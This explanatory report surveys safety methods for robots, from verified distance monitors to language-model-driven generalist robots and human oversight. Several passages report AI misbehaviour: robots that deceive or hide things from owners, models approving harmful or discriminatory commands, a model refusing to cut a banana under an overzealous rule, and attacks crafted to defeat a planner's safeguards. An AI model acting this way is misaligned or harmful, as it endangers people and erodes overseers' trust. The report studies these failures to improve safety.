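With *α* back at 1, calculating the whole approach step by step shows that the robot hits the dog at about 0.53 m/s. At that moment the sensor still reads 0.4 metres, so the filter calculates *h* as 0.4 − 0.53²/2 = 0.26, which is well above zero. Every command met the filter's condition when calculated from the sensor reading, but the guarantee failed because it applies to the true distance.

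In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure with a Segway that had to stay behind a line two metres ahead. In simulation, they drove it forward at 1 m/s with a position estimate 0.4 metres too far back, and it crossed the line after three seconds. A real Segway that estimated its position with a camera also crossed the line, while its estimated position stayed on the safe side.

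They fixed this by making the filter allow for any true position within 0.4 metres of the estimate, and the Segway then stayed behind the line. A simple version for the household robot would subtract 40 centimetres from every reading. If a reading was accurate, the robot would only stop 40 centimetres early.

The repair works only if the largest possible error is known. That is a reasonable requirement for a laser scanner in good condition, but much harder to meet for a learned model that may miss a black dog on a black rug. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the worst-case error of such a model to how densely its training data cover the possible situations, so the bound is likely to be weakest for unusual scenes. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that most variants of the method don't address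 the problem because they assume that the true state is available.

### Safe-ROS and the nuclear inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular collection of software for connecting sensors, planners and motors. A control system finds the robot's position from laser scans, plans a path and issues speed commands, while a separate safety system watches for hazards. A small program between the planner and the motors forwards each speed command unchanged. When the safety system sends a stop signal, the program sends zeros instead until the stop signals end.

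The researchers applied this to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, where robots can spare people exposure to radiation. They gave the safety system a single rule: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Using a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, they proved that whenever the safety program records in its memory that the robot is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also proved, for a model of the forwarding program, that a stop signal always changes speed commands to zero.

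The main property is weaker than the rule it came from. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker couldn't express one. The safety program itself adds the belief "stopped" after issuing the stop command, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. With braking of 1 m/s², a robot moving faster than about 0.32 m/s can't stop within 5 centimetres, even if it reacts instantly.

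Tests addressed some of these gaps. In a simulated waste store, the monitor stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the path planner. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped whenever it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

Benjumea and colleagues state that a full safety argument still needs to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance. Their proof doesn't cover sensing errors, message delays or unreliable motors, and they haven't established how the interaction of the robot's two subsystems makes the whole robot safe. In the prototype, both subsystems share a computer and a laser scanner, so both could lose their scanner data if the scanner broke. The researchers aim to separate the subsystems, and acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the monitor's present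 job. Software would be more useful for harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

### LeanSafeHRC and its seven test states

The Safe-ROS team proved its result for a model of the forwarding program, but the robot runs separate Python code, and someone could make a mistake in translating one into the other. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, avoids this problem by writing a monitor in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs are about the same definitions that run.

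The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. It compares the measurements with thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels and selects an action. Rashid proved that the monitor always selects the mildest action that the safety policy permits at that risk level. Another theorem shows that the robot may continue unhindered only if the monitor has classified the risk as "safe".

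Rashid then ran the monitor on seven states from an imagined assembly job:

| State | Risk level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present | Safe | Continue |
| Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance | Warning | Reduce speed |
| Person at a safe distance, robot too fast | Warning | Reduce speed |
| Person within the stop distance | Danger | Protective stop |
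| Person at a safe distance, contact force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
| Person at a safe distance, emergency signal on | Emergency | Emergency stop |

All seven results were as intended, and Lean also checked proofs of them. The state with excessive contact force is odd, because a robot can hardly press on somebody at a safe distance. One of the readings is presumably wrong, and stopping is a sensible response.

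Rashid hasn't yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors, and leaves users to set the thresholds. The theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, even a stop distance of one millimetre. The monitor also evaluates each state separately and has no input for the person's speed, so it would treat a child running towards the robot like an adult walking away from it at the same distance.

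### What a proof covers and what it assumes

Tests cover only a sample of the monitor's possible inputs, so they can miss mistakes. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than" in a rarely used branch, the robot may work normally for months until that branch runs. A proof of the right property covers every possible input and rules out such mistakes, but it protects people and animals only if several assumptions hold.

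A monitor depends on its sensors to detect people and animals in time. Bansal and colleagues use a laser-based detector that provably finds an obstacle *x* metres away if its height is at least *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. If *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres (invented values), the guarantee covers a 25-centimetre-high dog only within 7.5 metres. A taxi that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that distance only if it is going slower than about 37 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. At 50 km/h, the detection guarantee still holds, but it no longer ensures that the taxi detects the dog in time to stop.

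The robot also has to move as the model predicts. If a wet floor halves the household robot's deceleration to 0.5 m/s² and the robot starts braking half a metre from the dog, it hits the dog at 0.71 m/s. Engineers can include such uncertainty in the model, which makes the robot's movement slower or more cautious, but they have to anticipate conditions such as a wet floor.

The hardest assumption to check is that the monitor's condition describes the harm. Choosing that condition is a matter of validation, which a proof checker can't do. A monitor that tested only whether the road ahead was clear would have let the taxi drive over Kit Kat. A perfectly enforced distance limit wouldn't stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot hob, which is one reason some developers are trying monitors that use language models.

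### The cost of false stops

Engineers can compensate for sensors they don't fully trust with wider safety margins, but the robot will then stop more often when nothing is wrong. Even a monitor that wrongly detects danger only once in 100,000 checks will stop the robot about every three hours if it checks ten times a second.

Bansal and colleagues measured the trade-off in a driving simulator by making a car's learned software miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car without a monitor crashed in all ten runs, and the cars with monitors never did. When it was in the next lane, nobody was in danger. The car without a monitor finished all ten runs, but a monitor that braked for anything nearby let it finish only one. (The simulator ended a run whenever emergency braking brought the car to a full stop.)

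A third version let the monitor use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that it only eased off the throttle for most obstacles in the next lane. This version finished seven of ten runs. Safety engineers usually forbid a monitor to rely on unverified software, but the researchers proved that this use preserves the original guarantee if lane detection works correctly and is independent of obstacle detection. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary, so it doesn't cover a dog running into the road.

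False stops can also lead people to disable the monitor. A farmer whose feed pusher stops twenty times a night will be tempted to turn its monitor off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

Stopping a robot in a barn is usually harmless in itself, but it may cause other problems. Curious cows may gather around the stationary robot and keep it from restarting while others wait for feed, and someone then has to walk in among the cattle to free it. A robot can also get stuck when its sensor readings are correct. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a filter can create unwanted resting points, where the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.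 A cow lying across the route could cause this, because the filter would cancel every command to move forward.

In traffic, a false stop can injure people directly. A taxi that brakes hard from 50 km/h for a plastic bag exposes its passengers to the same risk of a rear-end collision as one that brakes for a dog, but without protecting an animal. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft, where false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly because people can almost always take the stairs. A slow feed pusher is closer to the lift door, since it can tolerate more needless stops than a taxi can. A taxi needs a monitor that raises few false alarms and can respond more mildly than with an emergency stop. The monitor can't reduce false alarms by missing more real hazards, because a pedestrian it fails to detect may die.

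## Robots that learn and take open-ended instructions

A monitor can only check conditions that somebody has written down. That list is short for a feed pusher, but a household robot that accepts any spoken instruction can do harm in more ways than its designers could list. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalist robot" to mean a machine that takes a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, and acts on the world accordingly. A broadly trained AI model connects the instruction to the movement.

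### From an instruction to a movement

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *VLSA* (2025) divides the process into encoding, fusion and decoding. If a resident says "put the red cup in the sink", the model encodes the camera image and the words as lists of numbers. It then fuses them, linking "red cup" to the part of the image that shows the cup, and decodes the result into motor commands.

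Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, represent an action as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for whether it is open or closed. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, the cameras take a new image, and the cycle repeats. On their physical arm, the model ran twice a second. They write the model as a probability distribution,

*π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ, x)*

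where *aₜ* is the action at time *t*, *o₀* to *oₜ* are the observations so far and *x* is the instruction. Developers train the model to give the actions in their demonstrations a high probability. Nothing in the formula represents harm. Unless the demonstrations include refusals, the model learns only to carry out instructions.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the turning point was RT-2, a model that treated robot actions as tokens, the small units in which language models process text. This let its developers train it on web data and robot demonstrations together, so it could use information from the web about objects such as cups and sinks.

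Some robots have a second model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model monitors the room, breaks the task into steps and passes each step to a VLA model.

### Why the operating domain is hard to state

Lely can define most of the Vector's domain with figures for slope, temperature and load. A household robot's domain would also have to cover what people ask for and what is in the room. In a kitchen with 100 movable objects, the instruction "put this on that" has 9,900 possible meanings. Most are harmless, but one is to put a tea towel on a portable hotplate, and some are harmful only if a toddler is in the room.

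The training data don't define a boundary either. Sinha and colleagues point out that robot developers often can't see what data went into the models they build on. They also question what "outside the training distribution" could mean for a model trained on the internet. A scene can also be new even when everything in it is familiar.

A maker could limit the robot to a fixed list of tasks, such as clearing tables and loading dishwashers. Testers could then cover a much larger share of what the robot might be asked to do, but the buyer would lose most of the robot's generality. Google DeepMind instead restricts where its reasoning model may be used. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars users from applying the model to safety-critical work. This includes settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which arguably covers a kitchen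 with a gas hob.

### Gentle movements with dangerous results

Suppose a resident tells a robot to clean the kitchen. The robot pours bleach into a bucket, wipes the floor, and ten minutes later adds a cleaner that contains ammonia. The mixture gives off toxic gas, even though the robot's arm has moved slowly, touched nobody and spilled nothing. The resident never said not to mix bleach and ammonia because, as Sinha and colleagues say of this example, some expectations go unspoken.

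Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean, not only on distance, speed and force. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe it as common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them, give whole blueberries to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a heater. Ertle's plastic bowl on a hot hob is another example.

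In most of these cases neither the object nor the movement is dangerous by itself, so a list of forbidden objects or movements wouldn't help much. In the bleach case, the robot also has to remember what it poured into the bucket earlier, because a picture of the bucket doesn't show that.

### Contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into three groups. One group is contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider circumstances as well as the robot's physical state. These include collisions and falls, as well as semantic hazards such as the blanket on the heater.

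Misalignment is behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, although the user means no harm. The robot may make a wrong plan, or carry out a right plan badly, for example by crushing a bag of crisps it was meant to fetch. Its stated reasoning may also contradict what it does, which makes faults hard to find. The category also includes offensive gestures, robots that merely seem unsafe to people, and long-term worries such as robots that gather resources or hide things from their owners. Sinha and colleagues draw on experiments with AI systems that had no bodies for the entries on deception and collusion, so these entries are the most speculative.

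Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack it. Misuse ranges from a teenager testing which instructions the robot will accept to attempts to hurt someone. An attacker might also tamper with the robot's connection to a model running in a data centre, or edit a warning sign out of the camera image.

The same injury can fall into any of the groups. Toxic gas in a kitchen could result from a robot that doesn't know the chemistry, one that knows it but doesn't act on that knowledge, or one that follows a malicious instruction. The groups are useful because their remedies differ, but an accident investigator couldn't tell from the mixed chemicals alone which group applies.

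### Do physical and semantic safety lie on one spectrum?

Sinha and colleagues argue that there is no clear line between physical and semantic safety. They describe a spectrum with two axes, which are how much the judgement depends on context and how long harm takes to follow. Geometry is enough to predict a collision, which causes harm immediately, but not a fire that may start an hour after a blanket is left on a heater.

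They are right that the distinction isn't sharp. Even a force limit depends on whether the robot is touching an adult's chest or a toddler's, so the robot has to identify who is there. But hazards can't be placed on a single scale, because the context needed to recognise them and the delay before they cause harm don't always increase together. Recognising the danger in handing someone a knife blade first takes an understanding of knives, yet the cut is immediate. A heavy pan that a robot leaves balanced on the edge of a shelf is a purely geometric hazard, but it may not fall until somebody slams a door the next day.

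An engineer mainly needs to know whether the dangerous condition can be written down and measured, and this can change. Once a programmer has thought of bleach and ammonia, a rule can forbid the robot to empty both into one bucket, which leaves the problem of reading labels and keeping a record. The spectrum also doesn't justify replacing a verified distance monitor with a language model's judgement. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one set of methods could cover the whole range, and until one does, a generalist robot needs both kinds of method.

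### Can written rules help?

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had models generate such rules from pictures of dangerous scenes. They then improved the rules automatically by having a model repeatedly invent a situation that breaks a rule and amend the rule to cover it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a surgical robot from operating on patients, so an amendment allows for minimising harm.

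The researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. They used models to add hazards to ordinary photographs and to turn American hospital injury reports into short scenarios. In one example, a child watches a recycling robot that has orders to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The model under test judges whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks its constitution, and the score is how often it agrees with human raters. In a second, adversarial mode, the researchers prompt the model to swap good and bad but to obey its constitution strictly.

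| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short "good person" rules, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The researchers' headline figure of 84.3% is an average over both modes. In normal mode, their best constitution overall scores only about four percentage points higher than having no rules, and a much shorter one does slightly better. Long, specific rules are mainly useful when something has corrupted the model's judgement. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, the top scores are probably partly due to luck.

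The winning constitution is almost 300,000 characters long. This slows the model down, and few owners would read it. Rules can also have unintended effects. In a live trial, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because a rule in its constitution required it to protect fragile items.

Those results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested stronger models on a new version of the benchmark. The three best identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Accuracy also fell on videos, by 27% for one model and 40% for another. The researchers then gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could handle.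 Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke those limits.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer reasoning model does better on tests of this kind, and that it halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company has also introduced a benchmark that tests whether a reasoning model refuses to pass unsafe steps to a VLA model and asks for help when uncertain.

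### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

A model that correctly answers questions about knives may still hand one to a baby. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in meaning, such as handing over a toy or a knife. Without the toy task for comparison, a robot that dropped the knife through clumsiness would look cautious.

The researchers trained four VLA models on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. The researchers then tested one of the models, Physical Intelligence's π₀, on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction. They used a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. On average, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the baby, it completed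 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones.

For mixing cleaning products they were 29% and 17%, probably because the task is long and the arm often failed to grasp something along the way, rather than because of any restraint. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the dangerous tasks, but in 61% it reached the point just before the harm became irreversible.

Adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm backs away from a dangerous task cut the rate at which the real arm completed dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, with little change in performance on safe tasks. This is an impressive result for a simple measure, but the test hazards apparently came from the same families as those in the training refusals, and in simulation the remaining failures occurred mostly where safe and dangerous instructions looked alike. The result therefore doesn't show that the arm would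 refuse a kind of hazard missing from its training data.

A separate model that monitored the scene and could stop the arm had different weaknesses. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away valuables. It also raised false alarms in a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

### The newest models, with and without safety gates

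General-purpose AI models can now control a robot arm directly, without special training for it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In some tasks the robot should refuse, such as when told to put a phone in water. In others it should take a detour, such as carrying a cup around a laptop. In another task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards the basket. The remaining tasks involve misleading instructions planted in the scene, or facts from earlier, such as an allergy. The researchers counted potential harm as harm, including carrying a knife over someone's hand.

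They also built a system of safety gates. A small, fast model looks at the camera images and a written safety policy before the task starts, before each action, and before the gripper opens or pours. If it rejects an action, the main model has to plan again.

| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | The same with gates | Harmful runs on the physical arm | The same with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
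| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gates reduced harm for every model. For the two models that the researchers timed, they lengthened the average simulated run by less than 2%. They worked worst with models that followed instructions poorly or moved the arm erratically, because rejecting an action doesn't ensure that the model's next one will be sensible.

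Thirteen harmless runs are weak evidence of safety. If the tasks were a random sample, a robot that causes harm in 21% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13 runs. All four models with no harmful physical runs failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing a small knife to a person. They often didn't start, or raised the arm and then declined. This is safe, but it doesn't show that the robot can do such tasks safely with people.

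### Harmful instructions and a guardrail

People can also make a robot act unsafely by what they tell it, on purpose or by accident. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues examined language models meant to direct robots. They gave the models access to personal information such as gender, nationality and religion. They based the harmful tasks on research and FBI reports about technology-based abuse, such as stalking with hidden cameras, according to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

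A model fails this test if it approves a single harmful instruction, so the finding doesn't measure how often a robot would do harm, and a robot might not be able to carry out what the model approves. Still, the finding shows that refusing most harmful instructions isn't good enough for a machine that may receive thousands. The researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Their results on discrimination also illustrate that a robot can wrong someone without injuring them, for example by guarding valuables only when guests of one nationality visit.

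*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail that interprets safety rules with a language model separate from the one that receives the user's instruction. The separate model is not given that instruction. It uses the robot's current map of places and objects to translate general rules, such as "do not harm humans", into precise constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. A conventional program then checks the robot's proposed plan against the constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks any.

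The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot, using instructions crafted to defeat the planner's safeguards. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Because the instructions were deliberate attacks, the 92.3% figure does not represent ordinary use.

They also proved that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but whether those constraints are the right ones depends on the language model and the map. If the map shows a bucket but not the bleach in it, the guardrail lacks the information needed to forbid adding ammonia, so a plan that adds it could still satisfy every constraint.

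### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot that is unsure what to do can ask for help, but it needs a rule for when to ask. A language model's stated confidence isn't enough by itself, because it may be systematically too high. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues applied a statistical method called conformal prediction to this problem. The robot keeps a set of plausible actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It acts if the set contains only one action and asks for help if there are more.

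Suppose a developer chooses 80% and has nine practice tasks with known right answers. The model gives the right action these probabilities, from highest to lowest: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. With *n* practice tasks and a target of 1 − *ε*, the threshold is the value at position

*k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉*

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 8, so the threshold is 0.30. A new task of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the other nine. There is therefore an 8 in 10 chance that its right action scores at least 0.30 and gets into the set.

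| Instruction | Probabilities from the model | Set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the milk away" | Fridge 0.93, cupboard 0.07 | Fridge | Acts |
| "Put the bowl away" | Cupboard 0.55, dishwasher 0.38, bin 0.07 | Cupboard, dishwasher | Asks |
| "Give Mia some grapes" | Whole grapes 0.85, quartered grapes 0.15 | Whole grapes | Acts |

If Mia is an adult, all three responses are fine. If Mia is two and the developer collected the practice tasks in homes without children, the robot hands her a choking hazard without asking. The method works as designed, but its guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the practice tasks, and here they don't. If the right action reached 0.30 in only six out of ten tasks in the new home, the set would contain it 60% of the time instead of 80%, and the robot's own figures would not show the drop.

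The developer can recalibrate with tasks from the new home, but high targets require many of them. A 99% target requires at least 99 practice tasks, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the robot would have to include every action and always ask. The guarantee is also an average across tasks, so a robot that is nearly always right on tasks involving milk could reach 80% even if it is often wrong on tasks involving toddlers.

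Later work improves parts of this approach. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model write out an explanation before it scores the options, since conformal prediction works less well when the model reasons poorly. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives each robot in a team its own set, so that people can see which robot needs help. Its guarantee assumes that the robots carry out their chosen actions successfully, but the arm in the cleaning-product test often failed to do so.

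Sinha and colleagues doubt that uncertainty alone will reveal every dangerous situation, and warn that a robot that asks too often can overwhelm the people who answer. Even when the robot asks rarely, those people may not be able to answer well.

### What question-answering tests and simulations establish

Developers can't test these robots mainly by letting them make dangerous mistakes in real homes. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect safety arguments to rely heavily on question-answering tests, simulations and small numbers of physical trials.

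Question-answering tests measure whether a model recognises a danger once somebody has described it. In one of Jindal and colleagues' scenarios, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. A robot in the same room would have to notice the small white object for itself, and the lower scores on video suggest that this is harder. A robot may also fail to act on what its model knows. Chen and colleagues suspect that training a model on actions can suppress or bypass its existing knowledge about safety.

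Many tests also only require a model to judge whether something is safe or unsafe. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, consider this inadequate and built 1,632 tasks that also test how a model responds to a risk. For example, a robot that identifies a pan fire must also know not to pour water on it.

Safety checks can also be too slow. In preliminary tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds for each check, long enough for a toddler to cross the kitchen several times. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists benchmarks that measure timely responses in simulations and videos, but finds none that times the whole process on a real robot.

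Simulations test a robot's actions, and they make large numbers of trials practical. Zhu and colleagues ran 3,312 simulated trials but only 143 physical ones. Simulated results can carry over to physical robots. Chen and colleagues found that skill at safe tasks brings skill at dangerous ones, both in simulation and on a real arm. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which rarely declined tasks near simulated people, became much more hesitant near real ones. A simulator also includes only the hazards that its makers modelled, so in one without chemistry, a robot could mix bleach and ammonia with no harmful result. *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that trials in which the scene is reset each time don't show that a robot can recover from a mistake. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) concludes that the evidence, which is mainly simulated, doesn't establish sustained autonomy in the physical world.

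Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than passes. A model that fails to identify the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia in a written test shouldn't be used to clean a kitchen, while one that answers correctly is only ready for a physical trial. The robot can do this trial without endangering anybody by pouring water from bottles with real labels next to a mannequin, which tests its perception, memory and movement together. But a mannequin won't grab the bottle, so the trial reveals little about how the robot would respond to a toddler.

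## Human oversight and its limits

A robot that asks for help or waits for somebody to clear an alarm passes its problem to a person. That person's ability to act as the last layer of protection, catching what the sensors, monitors and training have missed, depends on when they become involved, what they can see and what they can do.

### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

A person is in the loop if they must approve or perform an action, and on the loop if they watch the robot and can intervene. Others only review records afterwards. The same robot can have people in all three roles:

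| Robot | In the loop | On the loop | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pusher | A farmer clears an alarm before the robot moves again | A farmhand in the alley can stop it | The farmer reads the night's alarms at breakfast |
| Warehouse humanoid | A worker approves each bin | A supervisor carries a stop button | A manager reviews the week's stops |
| Household robot | A resident confirms where a bowl goes | A resident in the room can say "stop" | The maker's staff study a recording of an accident |
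| Driverless taxi | A remote worker answers a question that the car is waiting on | A test driver sits at the wheel | Engineers go through the log of a collision |

Oversight roles differ most when the person does nothing. Suppose a household robot is about to pour an ammonia cleaner into a bucket of bleach while the resident is in the shower. The robot waits if the resident has to approve each bottle, but pours if the resident can only call "stop". A resident who reads the log in the evening can take as long as they like to work out what went wrong, but can at best prevent a second accident. Requiring approval protects people only if waiting is safe, so it works better for pouring chemicals than for braking.

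### The supervisor in European Union law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation provides for a person on the loop. It defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance of autonomous mobile machinery through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machinery limited orders.

The supervisor must receive complete and accurate information about the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, including alerts to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require their intervention. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They must be able to do so only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

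That last rule seems to conflict with the word "non-permanent". It probably means that the device must be on, but the person doesn't have to be looking at it. A farmer could then sleep while the feed pusher makes its rounds, as long as an alert would reach them. The rules for this function set no response time and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

The machine must perform its safety functions itself, even under remote orders. If a supervisor restarts a humanoid without noticing an order picker behind a pallet, the humanoid must still detect the picker and stay where it is. Emergency stop devices may back up other safeguards but not replace them. Under the regulation, designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Together, these rules mean a manufacturer can't make up for an unsafe machine by promising that somebody will watch it.

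### The argument for a supervisor

The argument that a human supervisor makes a robot safe runs roughly as follows:

1. The supervisor will notice a dangerous situation in time.
2. They will understand it well enough to choose the right response.
3. They will have an action available that prevents the harm.
4. They will be free to take that action.
5. A supervised robot is therefore safe.

The supervisor can prevent an accident only if all the premises hold in the same incident. If each held independently 90% of the time (an invented figure), the supervisor would prevent about 66% of the accidents.

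Long before there were driverless taxis, psychologists had reason to doubt that people could reliably monitor automated systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what automation leaves for people to do in industrial plants and aircraft. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do this monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

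Bainbridge also pointed out that designers install a computer because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Nobody can check a fast computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, so a person supervising a humanoid can judge only whether the robot's behaviour looks acceptable.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the driving system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

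| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The driving system detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
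| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h |

The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had programmed a delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. If a crash was unavoidable by the time the delay ended, the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. To avoid possible interference between Volvo's radar and its own, Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic emergency braking, which left the operator as almost the only protection.

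The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator was streaming a video and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

By the NTSB's figures, supervision could have worked in the Uber case, so one operator watching a video doesn't prove that it is hopeless. But the NTSB described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. People are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rarer, so improving a driving system can make its supervisor worse at catching them.

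Uber had also made the job harder. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of operators at work. After the crash, the company restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. That is eight times Bainbridge's half hour, although there is more to look at on a road than on a quiet control panel.

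### How driverless vehicles get help today

When a car has no operator on board, the human role moves to an office. Some robotaxis also have no onboard controls for a person to take over. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators are clearing the way for cars without steering wheels and eventually without brake pedals.

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote workers do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its specialists can only give information or advice. If nobody responds to a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described similar work, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and said that the car can reject the advice.

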